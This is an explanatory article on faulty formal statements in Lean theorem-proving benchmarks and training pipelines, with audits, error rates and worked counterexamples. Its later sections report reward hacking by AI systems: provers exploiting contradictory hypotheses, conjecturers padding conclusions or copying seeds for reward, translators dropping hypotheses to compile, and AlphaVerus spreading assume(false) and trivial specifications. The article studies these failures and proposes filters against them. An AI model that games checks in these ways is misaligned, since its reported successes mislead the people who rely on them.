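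Subtraction can even reverse a result. One FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, while N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. In the natural numbers, where subtraction never goes below 0, b² − 4b + 5 is 5 for every b from 1 to 4. N then loses 1 and 2 and becomes a proper subset of M, but the formal statement still claims that M is a proper subset of N.

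Division by zero often enters through numbering. Mathematicians usually count from 1, but Lean's standard finite index type starts at 0. A ProofNet exercise is to prove that

(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²) · (Σ bⱼ²/j), with j running from 1 to n.

One Lean version lets j run from 0 to n − 1. With n = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 1, the left side is 1. On the right, the first sum is 0 · 1 = 0 and the second is 1/0, which Lean defines as 0, so the statement reduces to 1 ≤ 0.

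One miniF2F problem with square roots concerns real numbers x for which √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2. The prover must show that x is at least −1 and less than 1 − √31/8. A human reader knows that x cannot be below −1, since √(x + 1) would have no real value. The formal statement includes this as a hypothesis. Without it, the theorem would be false, because Lean treats the square root of a negative number as 0. At x = −2, Lean would compute √5 − √(−1) as √5 − 0, which satisfies the inequality.

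Rounding in whole-number division can make a statement vacuous. The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` has a hypothesis about the fourth root of 11, which one version writes as `(11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)`. Lean treats this 1 / 4 as division of natural numbers, which gives 0, so the fourth root of 11 becomes 11⁰ = 1. The hypothesis that a certain power of it equals 1/5 then becomes the false equation 1 = 1/5. The tactic `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the numbers in that hypothesis, is enough to finish the proof.

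Default values can also make a true statement harder to prove. Another miniF2F problem gives the equation

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53

and the conclusion x = 3/4. On paper, the equation implies that no denominator is zero. In Lean the left side has a value even at x = −3, x = −4 and x = −11/3, where a denominator vanishes. These values are 8/3, 3 and 2, none of which equals 144/53, so the theorem remains true. But the prover must rule out these cases separately, and a participant in Rute's thread found that the usual tactic for clearing fractions would not work until he had done so.

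In the same thread, Joseph Myers described his rule for formalizing Olympiad problems. If a division or root appears in a hypothesis, he adds a hypothesis that its input is valid. If one appears in the conclusion, he requires the prover to show that its input is valid as well. He omits these conditions only where they are obvious.

### Variables that nobody declared

Lean can also change a statement while processing it. By default, if a theorem uses a short name that nobody has declared, Lean adds that name as a new variable. This saves experienced users typing, but a translator's slip then compiles without an error.

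Voss found an example in another ProverBench problem, where the task is to prove that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ for positive integers. The translator introduced z as a name for xᵐ + yⁿ inside a hypothesis, then wrote in the conclusion that 4kxy − 1 does not divide z. The name z has no meaning outside the hypothesis, so Lean created a second z that could be any number. When all five original variables equal 1, xᵐ + yⁿ is 2 and 4kxy − 1 is 3. The second z can be 3, so the formal statement is false.

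Sometimes such a statement is still true by luck. A ProverBench problem about the derivative of eˣ at x = e uses `e` without declaring it, so Lean treats `e` as an arbitrary real number. The theorem still holds because the derivative of the exponential function at any point equals its value there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off the automatic insertion with `set_option autoImplicit false`, which makes an undeclared name a compilation error.

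### An audit of five benchmarks

To find errors like these on a large scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that inspect formal statements. For each division a / b, one program tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero, and reports the division if the proof attempt fails. Other programs search for counterexamples among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

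The team ran the programs on 13 released variants of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench and presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 1,518 were possible divisions by zero, 796 were subtractions of natural numbers, 540 were uses of functions such as the square root outside their usual domain, and 538 were whole-number divisions. For 398 findings, the programs also produced a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses conflict. Half of these certified findings concern axioms declared in ProverBench's problem files, which is a different fault from a mistranslation.

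Dividing the audit's 4,833 findings by the number of problems would not give an error rate, because the audit counts some problems more than once and one statement can produce several findings. The audit counts each of miniF2F's seven variants separately. Two of them contain the same formal statements, split differently into training and test problems, and each contributes 74 findings. The audit also counts both the full FormalMath set and a selection of 425 problems from it.

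Most findings are only warnings. The programs prove about 60 percent of the valid conditions they look for, so they flag many safe divisions. When the team checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, it found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms.

The programs also miss errors because they check only the Lean text and don't compare it with the original problem. For example, they don't flag an Olympiad statement that lacks its equality case. The team tested language models on this comparison, using 92 problems with known labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning detected 87 percent of the errors, but 70 percent of its alarms were false.

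### How errors move scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems by hand, all with certified errors, to test directly how such errors affect scores. The original statements were unprovable, so both provers solved none of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The false statements had therefore lowered the scores by adding impossible problems to the total. The team picked these 20 for their errors, so the test can't show how much a whole benchmark's score would change.

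Statements that are too weak raise pass rates. ProofNet# is a corrected version of ProofNet, and many of its corrections strengthen statements that were too easy. The provers that the team tested had lower pass rates after these repairs, but the team reports no figures. If a benchmark also contains errors that lower pass rates, its score may look plausible because the two effects partly cancel.

Both effects appear in the miniF2F benchmark. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh checked every formal statement by hand against its ordinary-language version and released two corrected sets, one simplified and one at competition level. After the corrections, leading provers scored significantly lower on problems that the old benchmark had oversimplified, and higher on problems that formalization errors had made unprovable.

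Even this careful human review missed some errors. The automatic audit certified eight findings, including three counterexamples, in each of the two corrected sets. It also produced more findings in total for the competition-level set than for a widely used older port (193 compared with 135), but most findings are warnings, so this does not show that the corrected set is worse.

### Error rates in human and machine translations

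Human reviews show more accurately how common the errors are. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports errors in 118 of the 371 entries (32 percent) in the Lean 4 version of ProofNet. The researchers went through the benchmark three times. Each time, they read every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and ran an automated prover to see whether its proofs exploited flaws they had missed.

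*ReForm* (2025) reports a similar figure. Three annotators with Lean experience judged each statement in a collection from miniF2F and ProofNet. By Hirtz and colleagues' count of the resulting labels, 289 of 859 statements (34 percent) are unfaithful, even though experts had prepared both benchmarks. The standard was strict, as the annotators rejected any miniF2F statement that gave away an answer the original problem left open.

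ProofNetVerif, a benchmark for testing automatic checks on autoformalization, has a much higher share of errors. Hirtz and colleagues report that 2,610 of its 3,752 candidate translations, or 70 percent, are labeled incorrect. However, a collection made to test such checks may not be a fair sample of any one translator's output.

Newer translation systems seem to do much better. Hirtz and colleagues built one that revises each statement in response to compiler errors and a language model's criticism. Using the model Qwen3.8-27B and given a solution to each problem, it produced translations that compiled and passed a test of faithfulness for 85.7 percent of the same 300 competition problems. Another language model, Gemma4-31B, graded the translations, and such grades may be generous. When Hirtz and colleagues ran a model-based check of their own on the 859 human-labelled statements, 12 percent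 of those it passed were unfaithful. Even so, 85.7 percent is far above the quarter of Codex's translations that Wu and colleagues judged perfect in 2022.

Single steps of a proof are easier to translate than whole theorems. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' natural-language proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 percent), but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19 percent). In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The faithful translation would not compile, so the system revised it until it did. This corrected the student's mistake, even though the system had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning when a step was wrong.

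## What provers do with wrong statements in training

A false statement normally adds nothing to the training set and only uses up attempts. Lin and colleagues print such a statement among the translations made for Goedel-Prover:

```
theorem log_example (x a : ℝ) (h₀ : Real.logb 10 x = a) (h₁ : a < 0) :
    0 < x ∧ x < 1 := by
  sorry
```

The original problem is to show that x lies between 0 and 1 if its base-10 logarithm is a negative real number. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value. The logarithm of −1/2 is therefore about −0.3, so x = −1/2 is a counterexample to the theorem. The prover failed in all 16 attempts. The team's other translation model wrote the hypothesis as x = 10ᵃ, which forces x to be positive, and the prover proved that version in 5 of 16 attempts.

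For another problem, the prover proved one translation in 14 of 16 attempts and never proved the other. The unproved translation is false too. It uses a variable before declaring it, so its conclusion is about an unrelated number. Lin and colleagues present both pairs as evidence that the style of a translation affects the prover. A simpler explanation is that the two unproved statements are false.

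False statements can take up much of the computation. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a forerunner of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, reports that at least 20 percent of the translated statements were incorrect even after filtering. Suppose a fifth of the statements are false, and a prover stops at its first accepted proof, needing four attempts on average for a true statement and making all 16 allowed attempts on a false one. The false statements then use half of all attempts. In reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same statement, attempts at a false statement give the model no signal, because they all receive the same reward.

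### How weak and vacuous statements become training data

Weak and vacuous statements, by contrast, often do add proofs to the training set. Xin and colleagues print two such theorems in their appendix, with complete proofs, as examples of successful translation. Here is one of them in simplified form:

```
theorem cubic (a : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = x ^ 3 - a * x - 1) :
    (∀ x, f x ≤ 0 → x < -1 ∨ x > 1) → a = 3 := by
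  sorry
```

The condition in the second line requires every x with f(x) ≤ 0 to be below −1 or above 1. But f(0) is −1 for every a, and 0 is in neither range, so no function of this form meets the condition and the theorem is vacuous. The prover's proof substitutes 0, 1 and −1 into the condition, though 0 alone gives a contradiction. The fault is in the original problem, which was translated faithfully.

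The other theorem, on binomial coefficients, is too weak. It has the form "for every n ≥ 2 there is a k such that, if k + 1 = n(n − 1)/2, a further claim holds". The prover can pick a k that makes the "if" part false, and the theorem is then true whatever the further claim is. Xin and colleagues call this translation "semantically faithful and effective". The proof uses only two general-purpose tactics, `simp` and `aesop`.

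Such proofs use techniques that also help in many proofs of correct statements, such as substituting a small number into a condition on all x. A model that trains on enough vacuous statements may also learn to look for a contradiction among the hypotheses before trying anything else. In moderation this is useful too, because a proof by cases often has branches that contradict the hypotheses.

Looking for a contradiction in a theorem's hypotheses wastes attempts when the hypotheses are consistent, but it can immediately prove a vacuous theorem, whose hypotheses contradict each other. Some rewards favour this habit. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, for example, receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). Deriving a contradiction in one tactic therefore earns the best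 possible return.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the fourth root of 11

The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` provides some evidence of this habit. Its faulty version contains the false hypothesis 1 = 1/5 because of rounding in the fourth root of 11. In Rute's forum thread, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved this version with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the conclusion with `False`, so the prover only has to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Kimina-Prover, a competing system, had not solved the problem, and Zhu said both teams had overlooked the error. He suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning.

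The prover used the contradiction in this proof, but that doesn't show that training taught it to look for contradictions. Human-written proofs also use `exfalso`, so the model could have learned the tactic from them. Provers routinely start by simplifying a numerical hypothesis with `norm_num at h`, and here that step finishes the proof without any search for errors. A single success among up to 8,192 attempts could also be a rare accident. In the same thread, Rute recalled that the original DeepSeek-Prover team had screened its statements for contradictory hypotheses. If Ren and colleagues did the same for their training statements, the model would have had fewer vacuous theorems to learn from.

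To test Zhu's suggestion, researchers could collect vacuous statements and pair each with a repaired version. They would run the model from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts, and count the proofs that derive a contradiction from the original hypotheses. If training taught the habit, this count should rise by more than the model's general improvement, measured on the repaired versions, can explain.

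They would also need to find out whether training rewarded such proofs. A simple test is to take each accepted proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with `False`, and run the proof again. If it still passes, it didn't depend on the conclusion. This test would miss some proofs that rely on a contradiction but also mention the conclusion. The most direct evidence would come from training a second model without these proofs and seeing whether it produced fewer of them. Nobody in the thread reported such an experiment.

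### Erdős Problem 124

A better-known case comes from Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, and concerns one of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with several different whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. If d₁, …, dᵣ are the bases, they must satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the weaker version of the problem, the list contains every power of each base, including the zeroth power, which is always 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once.

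A known result called Brown's criterion settles this version. Suppose that an ordered list starts with 1, and that each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all entries before it. Then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. To check the second condition, let M be the next entry. For each base d, let dᵐ be the smallest power that is at least M. The powers of d below M add up to

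1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (M − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this over all the bases gives at least M − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So M is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

The harder version allows only powers with exponent k or higher, for any chosen k ≥ 1, which excludes 1. It also requires the bases to have no common factor, since if all the bases were even, for example, every sum would be even. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the list of powers begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so Brown's criterion fails at the first entry and the short proof no longer works.

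Erdős stated the problem in three papers, but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that the omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed this until the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem. Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean within hours.

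Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. But Alexeev believed the Lean statement faithfully expressed a strengthened form of the conjecture as worded on a website of Erdős problems. If he was right, the error was in the website's wording, not in the translation into Lean. Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm the statement first.

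Alexeev was using a finished system, so the case shows nothing about what Aristotle learned in training. The same is true of a larger test that igorrivin (2026) reports in a self-published note, *From 67% to 97%*. Aristotle received 823 problems from an analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. It produced a complete, compiler-checked proof for 97.6 percent of them, but only 67.3 percent of the formal statements matched the problem. Even if every failure fell on a wrong statement, Aristotle proved the wrong theorem for at least 30 percent of the problems. A training loop that filtered proofs only by whether Lean accepted them would have kept all of those proofs.

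### Whether proofs of wrong statements are still useful

There is a strong case for keeping proofs of wrong statements in the training data. A prover has to prove the formal statement it receives, and the translator is responsible for matching that statement to the English problem. The proof's reasoning is valid even if the translation is wrong, and a mistranslated inequality may need the same techniques as the intended one. On this view, the proof is a correct solution to a different problem for training purposes, and it counts as a false accept only when measuring how many of the intended problems were solved.

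Hubert and colleagues write that each translated statement is a useful training problem "regardless of its fidelity" to the original, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. Their translator turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal ones. As AlphaProof trained on these, its success rate rose on benchmarks that people had formalized by hand, including a corrected version of miniF2F. With extra training on variants of each problem, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Any errors in the 80 million statements did not prevent the model from learning skills that work on carefully written ones.

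The argument is more convincing for weakened theorems, which may still need several steps of real mathematics, than for vacuous ones. A vacuous theorem about square roots may teach the prover nothing about them if its proof only shows that two hypotheses conflict. Training on such a proof is not dangerous in itself, but it takes a place in the training set that a better proof could have filled.

The 2022 experiment by Wu and colleagues is consistent with the argument but doesn't establish it. Their prover improved on miniF2F although only about a quarter of the hand-checked translations were perfect. If that share held for all 3,908 problems, about 990 translations were perfect, nearly as many as the 1,011 statements the prover proved. The gain could therefore have come mostly from faithful statements, mostly from unfaithful ones, or from a mixture.

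The training set also included human-written Isabelle proofs, and the published results don't include a run with extra training on those proofs alone. The experiment is also not a good test of vacuous statements, because only 26 of the 150 translations had missing or inconsistent assumptions, while 46 failed to match a definition or concept.

Xin and colleagues came closer to a direct test of statement filtering. Their model rated each formal statement on a five-step scale from "excellent" to "poor", and they normally discarded the lowest two grades. They trained one model on proofs of highly rated statements and another on an equal amount of data from poorly rated ones. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained base model solved 27.5 percent of the miniF2F test problems. Training on the poorly rated data raised this to 38.1 percent, and training on the highly rated data raised it to 42.6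 percent. The data they would normally have discarded therefore produced about 70 percent of the improvement that the highly rated data did.

But the rating prompt's criteria were relevance to current research, complexity and depth, interdisciplinary potential, community needs, and innovativeness, not faithfulness. A vacuous theorem with an impressive conclusion could therefore score higher than a faithful translation of an easy exercise. The experiment shows that choosing statements helps and that even unpromising ones have some value, but it does not show how much harm a mistranslation does.

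Faults in the benchmark probably do not explain the 4.5-point difference, which amounts to 11 of the 244 test problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* identifies 16 unprovable problems across the test and validation sets, but these cannot contribute to the difference because neither model can prove them. A vacuous problem such as `mathd_algebra_275` could favour a model that looks for contradictions, but one problem is worth only 0.4 points.

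A comparison by Lin and colleagues is also inconclusive. On the first attempt, 48 percent of the statements from one of their translation models passed a language model's check for faithfulness, compared with 80 percent from the other. Two provers, each trained on only one model's filtered statements, scored 56.5 and 56.2 percent on miniF2F. Either the filter had removed most of the difference in quality, or the remaining errors mattered little.

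A better experiment would train one prover on faithful statements and another on an equal number of unfaithful ones, matched for subject and proof length, and test both on carefully checked problems. None of these teams reports such an experiment. Without one, the most reasonable reading is that unfaithful statements are usually less valuable than faithful ones but seldom damage a prover's general ability.

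### Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses

Xin and colleagues tested for vacuous statements by replacing the conclusion of each translated statement with `False` and having their prover attempt the result. A proof of `False` meant that the hypotheses contradicted each other, so the team removed the statement. In one example, a hypothesis required every complex number z to satisfy z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. The prover derived a contradiction in one line by substituting z = 1. This test and the quality ratings together left 712,073 statements from a collection of 869,659 problems.

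A proof of `False` shows that a statement's assumptions are contradictory, but failing to find one does not show that they are consistent. Suppose that each attempt has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular contradiction. A test of 16 attempts will miss it 72 percent of the time. If the statement then stays in the training loop for five rounds of 16 attempts, the prover has an 80 percent chance of finding the contradiction, and the loop will count that proof as a success. So 58 percent of such statements would pass the test and later add a proof to the training set. Repeating the test in every round with the newest prover would catch more of them.

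The test can also miss a contradiction when the impossible condition is part of the theorem's conclusion. In `cubic`, the condition comes after the colon, so replacing the conclusion with `False` deletes it too. This leaves only the definition of f, which is consistent, so no proof of `False` exists. Moving all conditions in front of the colon before running the test would avoid this.

Removing a vacuous statement is also safer than repairing it automatically. One of Xin and colleagues' examples assumes that the determinant of a matrix has the same value D for all non-zero a, b and c, and concludes that D² = 154. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is not constant, and the prover found the contradiction. Their proposed correction defines D as the determinant for given a, b and c, and keeps the same conclusion. This version is false, because for a = b = c = 1 the determinant is 13, and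 13² is 169.

### Attempting the negation

To save computation on false statements, Xin and colleagues searched in parallel for a proof of the conclusion and a proof of its negation, both from the same hypotheses. Both searches stopped as soon as either succeeded. The team also added the proofs of negated conclusions to the training set, so even a false translation could yield a useful example.

As the paper defines it, this search can succeed only if the conclusion fails in every case the hypotheses allow. In `log_example`, the conclusion fails for x = −1/2 but holds for x = 1/2, so neither the conclusion nor its negation follows from the hypotheses, and both searches run to their limit. Disproving the whole theorem is much easier because it takes only one counterexample.

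In its main training loop, AlphaProof randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove a statement on each attempt, and it learns from both successful proofs and successful disproofs. Hubert and colleagues report that the proportion of statements proved or disproved rose steadily during training, leaving only a fraction of the dataset undecided.

Neither form of negation detects a vacuous statement, whose hypotheses contradict each other. Such a statement is true, so its full negation has no proof. With Xin and colleagues' method, the contradictory hypotheses imply both the conclusion and its negation, so the proof from whichever search finishes first enters the training set. Their remark that a proof of one shows the other to be unprovable holds only when the hypotheses are consistent.

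A statement that is too weak but has consistent hypotheses passes both tests. The binomial theorem above is an example. No contradiction follows from n ≥ 2, and the theorem can't be disproved because it is true. Its only fault is that it differs from the English problem, which neither test uses.

| Fault in the statement | Deriving `False` from the hypotheses | Disproving the whole theorem | Comparison with the original problem |
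|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | Yes, if the prover finds a disproof | Sometimes |
| Vacuous | Yes, if the prover finds the contradiction | No | Sometimes |
| Too weak, with consistent hypotheses | No | No | Sometimes |

### Language models as judges

For the comparison in the last column, trainers use language models as judges, as Lin and colleagues did for Goedel-Prover. They prompted the judge to check whether the translation represented the essential components, preserved the mathematics, kept the structure, and included every assumption and goal. The judge gave four verdicts, writing out its reasoning before each, and at least two had to be favourable.

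Coverage is the share of problems with at least one translation that compiled and satisfied the judge. Going from one attempt to eight raised it from 46 to 82 percent for one translation model and from 76 to 96 percent for the other. The extra attempts also gave unfaithful translations more chances to pass. Suppose the judge wrongly approves an unfaithful translation 20 percent of the time, with each verdict independent of the others. An unfaithful translation then has an 18 percent chance of getting at least two approvals out of four. If all eight translations of a problem are unfaithful, the chance that at least one passes is 80 percent. Real verdicts are not independent, but a pass is still weaker evidence of a faithful translation when a team has tried more translations of a difficult problem.

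Judges also detect some faults better than others. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.51 for missing or wrong conditions, but only 0.18 for mistranslated premises and goals, a class that includes contradictory hypotheses. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.) Judges and the logical tests complement each other, because omissions often produce weak statements that the tests miss, and a prover can find many contradictions that a judge overlooks.

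Most alarms in these tests were false, including 76 percent of GPT-5.2's. A training team with millions of statements can still discard everything the judge flags, as long as the judge does not flag hard problems much more often than easy ones.

Selecting problems by difficulty also removes some wrong statements. For reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues kept only problems that their prover had solved at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. They chose this range to balance difficulty, but it also excludes false statements, which the prover never solves, and many trivial ones, which it solves too often. The resulting model solved 60.4 percent of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 59.2 percent for one trained on a sample of all solved problems. This small gain may have nothing to do with faithfulness. A vacuous statement would remain if the prover found its contradiction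 in 4 of 16 attempts, for example.

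## When the trained system also writes the statements

A fixed translator makes mistakes by accident, and training the prover does not make them more common. But training the system that writes the statements can. If that system earns reward whenever a statement compiles or a prover proves it, an easy or empty statement counts as a success.

Suppose 1 percent of a model's statements are vacuous, and a prover proves 90 percent of these but only 20 percent of the others. If the model trains on the proved statements and then writes new ones in the same proportions, the odds of a vacuous statement grow by a factor of 4.5 each round. The vacuous share rises to 4 percent after one round, 17 percent after two and 48 percent after three. With a fixed translator, the share would stay at 1 percent.

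### Conjecturers that write problems for a prover

A conjecturer is a model that proposes formal statements for a prover to practise on. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) used one language model as both conjecturer and prover to overcome the shortage of new proofs that expert iteration runs into on a fixed set of problems. A conjecture is not translated from ordinary language, so it cannot be misformalized, but it can still be vacuous or useless.

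The conjecturer in *STP* trains on its own earlier conjectures, but only on those that the prover proved in at most a quarter of its attempts. This excludes trivial statements but not statements that are hard for uninteresting reasons, so *STP* adds further filters. It requires the proof to use a given seed lemma, removes duplicates, and drops the 20 percent of statements with the lowest ratio of shortest proof length to statement length. This last filter removes long statements with short proofs.

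The conjectures helped overall. STP proved 28.5 percent of the statements in Lean Workbook, while the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.1 percent. In its discussion of earlier work, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports, without giving figures, that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on certain topics even when the seed statements are diverse.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most theory of self-play concerns opponents, as in chess, whereas a prover and a conjecturer cooperate. A chess opponent can exploit a bad strategy and win, but a prover and a conjecturer can both earn reward from a worthless problem, so the reward gives neither an incentive to correct the other.

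Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a loop for about 200 rounds and measured how it degenerated. They took 3,323 target theorems from the statements released with Goedel-Prover. For each unsolved target, a conjecturer wrote a related problem that was meant to be simpler, and the prover made eight attempts at it. If s is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, the conjecturer's reward was

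R = (1 − s) · G,

or zero if no attempt succeeded or if s was in the top 30 percent of the batch. G is a score from a third model, the Guide, which rates the problem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and the redundancy of its premises as 0 or 1:

G = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

A complexity of 3 or 4 sets G to zero. To see what the Guide contributed, the team also trained a conjecturer on the factor 1 − s alone. After about 4 million generated attempts, this conjecturer began to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". More than 80 percent of its problems eventually had such conclusions, compared with less than 10 percent of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

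An invented example suggests why the reward favours "or":

```
theorem padded (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) :
    x ^ 3 < 0 ∨ x = -17 ∨ 2 * x < x ∨ 0 < x ^ 2 + x := by
  right; right; right
  positivity
```

Only the last alternative can be true, and a standard tactic proves it at once. A prover that picked one of the four at random would succeed a quarter of the time, so the problem looks hard even though its mathematics is easy. Adding alternatives would lower the success rate further and raise the reward.

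Without the Guide, the conjecturer supplied far more solvable problems, but the prover solved slightly fewer targets throughout training. Curves fitted to the results level off at 67.1 percent of targets with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it, and refitting on random halves of the data moved the first figure by about 1.1 points. Even the degenerate conjecturer was more useful than an untrained one, because the prover soon exhausted the untrained model's problems. But when the team removed both the Guide and the target from the conjecturer's input, the loop did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

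Bailey and colleagues based the Guide's instructions on flaws they noticed while reading problems from a long trial run. The resulting rubric does not cover contradictions between premises. If the prover finds a hidden contradiction in one attempt out of eight, the factor 1 − s is 7/8, its highest possible value. A vacuous problem with a short, relevant conclusion could therefore earn a high reward, and the measurements of length and "or" would not reveal it.

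Vacuous statements could also remain among the targets. The team had GPT-5 mini remove statements that were impossible to prove, but told it to treat statements with contradictory premises as solvable. This is logically correct, but the solve rate may therefore include proofs of vacuous theorems.

### A reward that favoured copies

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward problems for what the prover would learn from them. It uses the same 3,323 targets, but its conjecturer starts from a seed theorem that the prover has already solved. The reward compares two gradients, which describe how the prover's parameters would change if it trained on given proofs. One gradient, g, comes from proofs of the new conjecture, and the other, g₀, comes from the seed's proof. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them,

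r = g · g₀ / (‖g‖ ‖g₀‖),

which is 1 when both would move the parameters in the same direction.

The conjecturer sees the seed, so copying it is an easy way to make the gradients agree. By round 75, 96 percent of the conjectures eligible for reward were near-copies, meaning they shared more than 80 percent of their tokens with the seed by a standard measure of overlap. With a reward based only on difficulty, the figure had fallen below 1 percent by round 40. A separate audit found that 77.5 percent of the eligible conjectures in one round were exact copies apart from theorem names, variable names and spacing.

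The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the token overlap, so an identical statement receives no reward. Near-copies stayed below 0.5 percent from round 60 to round 150, and exact copies after renaming fell to 1.0 percent in the audit. The corrected system had solved 2,031 targets by round 150, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty-reward system, and it reached that system's final total with 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. The researchers ran each method only once, so the difference of 21 targets may be due to chance.

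Copying did surprisingly little harm to the solve rate. Between rounds 15 and 115, the version that copied solved an average of 3.1 more targets than the version using the difficulty reward, and the corrected version solved 13.6 more. The version rewarded only for novelty solved 7.9 fewer. Rewarding novelty also does little to prevent empty statements, because adding irrelevant clauses to a theorem lowers its overlap with the seed without adding mathematics.

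### Translators rewarded for compiling

A translator has an original problem to match, but a reward for compilation ignores it. The following statement compiles whatever the English problem was:

```
theorem problem : True := by
  sorry
```

A translator trained only on this reward could learn to produce it every time. Less extreme changes also earn the reward. The translator can delete a hypothesis that causes a type error. It can also write `sorry` in place of a difficult definition, so the theorem refers to an object nobody has defined.

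Hirtz and colleagues report that translators often make such changes when they revise a draft using compiler errors alone, dropping hypotheses or making them trivial to get a valid statement again. The student errors that LeanSide corrected, contrary to its instructions, came from a similar revision process. These systems do not train on the revised statements, so their results do not measure drift during training. But reinforcement learning with the same signal would reward the same repairs and make them more likely.

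A common-sense guard is to reward a translation only if it compiles and a language model judges it faithful. Suppose a faithful translation compiles with probability a and then satisfies the judge with probability t. A weakened translation compiles with probability b and fools the judge with probability f. The faithful one earns more on average only if

a · t > b · f.

With a = 0.5, t = 0.95 and b = 0.9, the judge can wrongly accept up to 53 percent of weakened translations before they earn more reward than faithful ones. For a harder problem, whose faithful translation compiles only 5 percent of the time, the limit is about 5 percent. A judge that wrongly accepts 10 percent would therefore be good enough for the first problem but not the second. Training may also raise f, since the translator can learn which kinds of omission the judge misses.

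Hirtz and colleagues' revision system applies the same double test and stops early only when a statement passes both parts. Its model-based rater checks for missing, wrong and extra conditions, including additions that make a theorem vacuous. The system also allows exactly one `sorry`, at the end of the main declaration, so a statement cannot leave objects undefined.

They measure final quality with a separate judge, which must return four favourable verdicts out of four. Trainers could use the same separation in reinforcement learning. If the training judge's scores rise but an independent judge's do not, the translator is probably exploiting the training judge. But two language models may miss the same errors, so people would still need to check a sample.

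### Specifications, code and proofs together

In verified programming, a specification states what a program must do, and a verifier checks a proof that the code does it for every permitted input. A system that writes the specification, the code and the proof can make its task easier by weakening the specification. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gave an early account of this in a self-improving loop.

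One paper describes a loop in which Llama 3.1 70B translated programs from Dafny, an established language for verified programming, into Verus, a verification tool for Rust. The source programs came with specifications, but the model had to write new ones in Verus. The loop added accepted translations to a pool of examples for later prompts and left the model's parameters unchanged. According to the paper's appendix, each prompt used a random half of the pool, so a bad example would appear in about half of later prompts.

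The bad example that spread was `assume(false)`, a command that tells Verus to accept a falsehood as true, which makes any program pass. Programmers use it temporarily while debugging a proof. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed their filters and ran the loop on 100 programs, one translation contained the command at first, and the model soon used it in every translation. The paper plots this growth, but its text doesn't give counts for each round.

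Blocking the command did not end the problem, because the model then produced trivial specifications and used a rarer debugging feature that permits infinite loops. A function that never returns cannot return a wrong answer, so a verifier that does not require it to finish can accept it.

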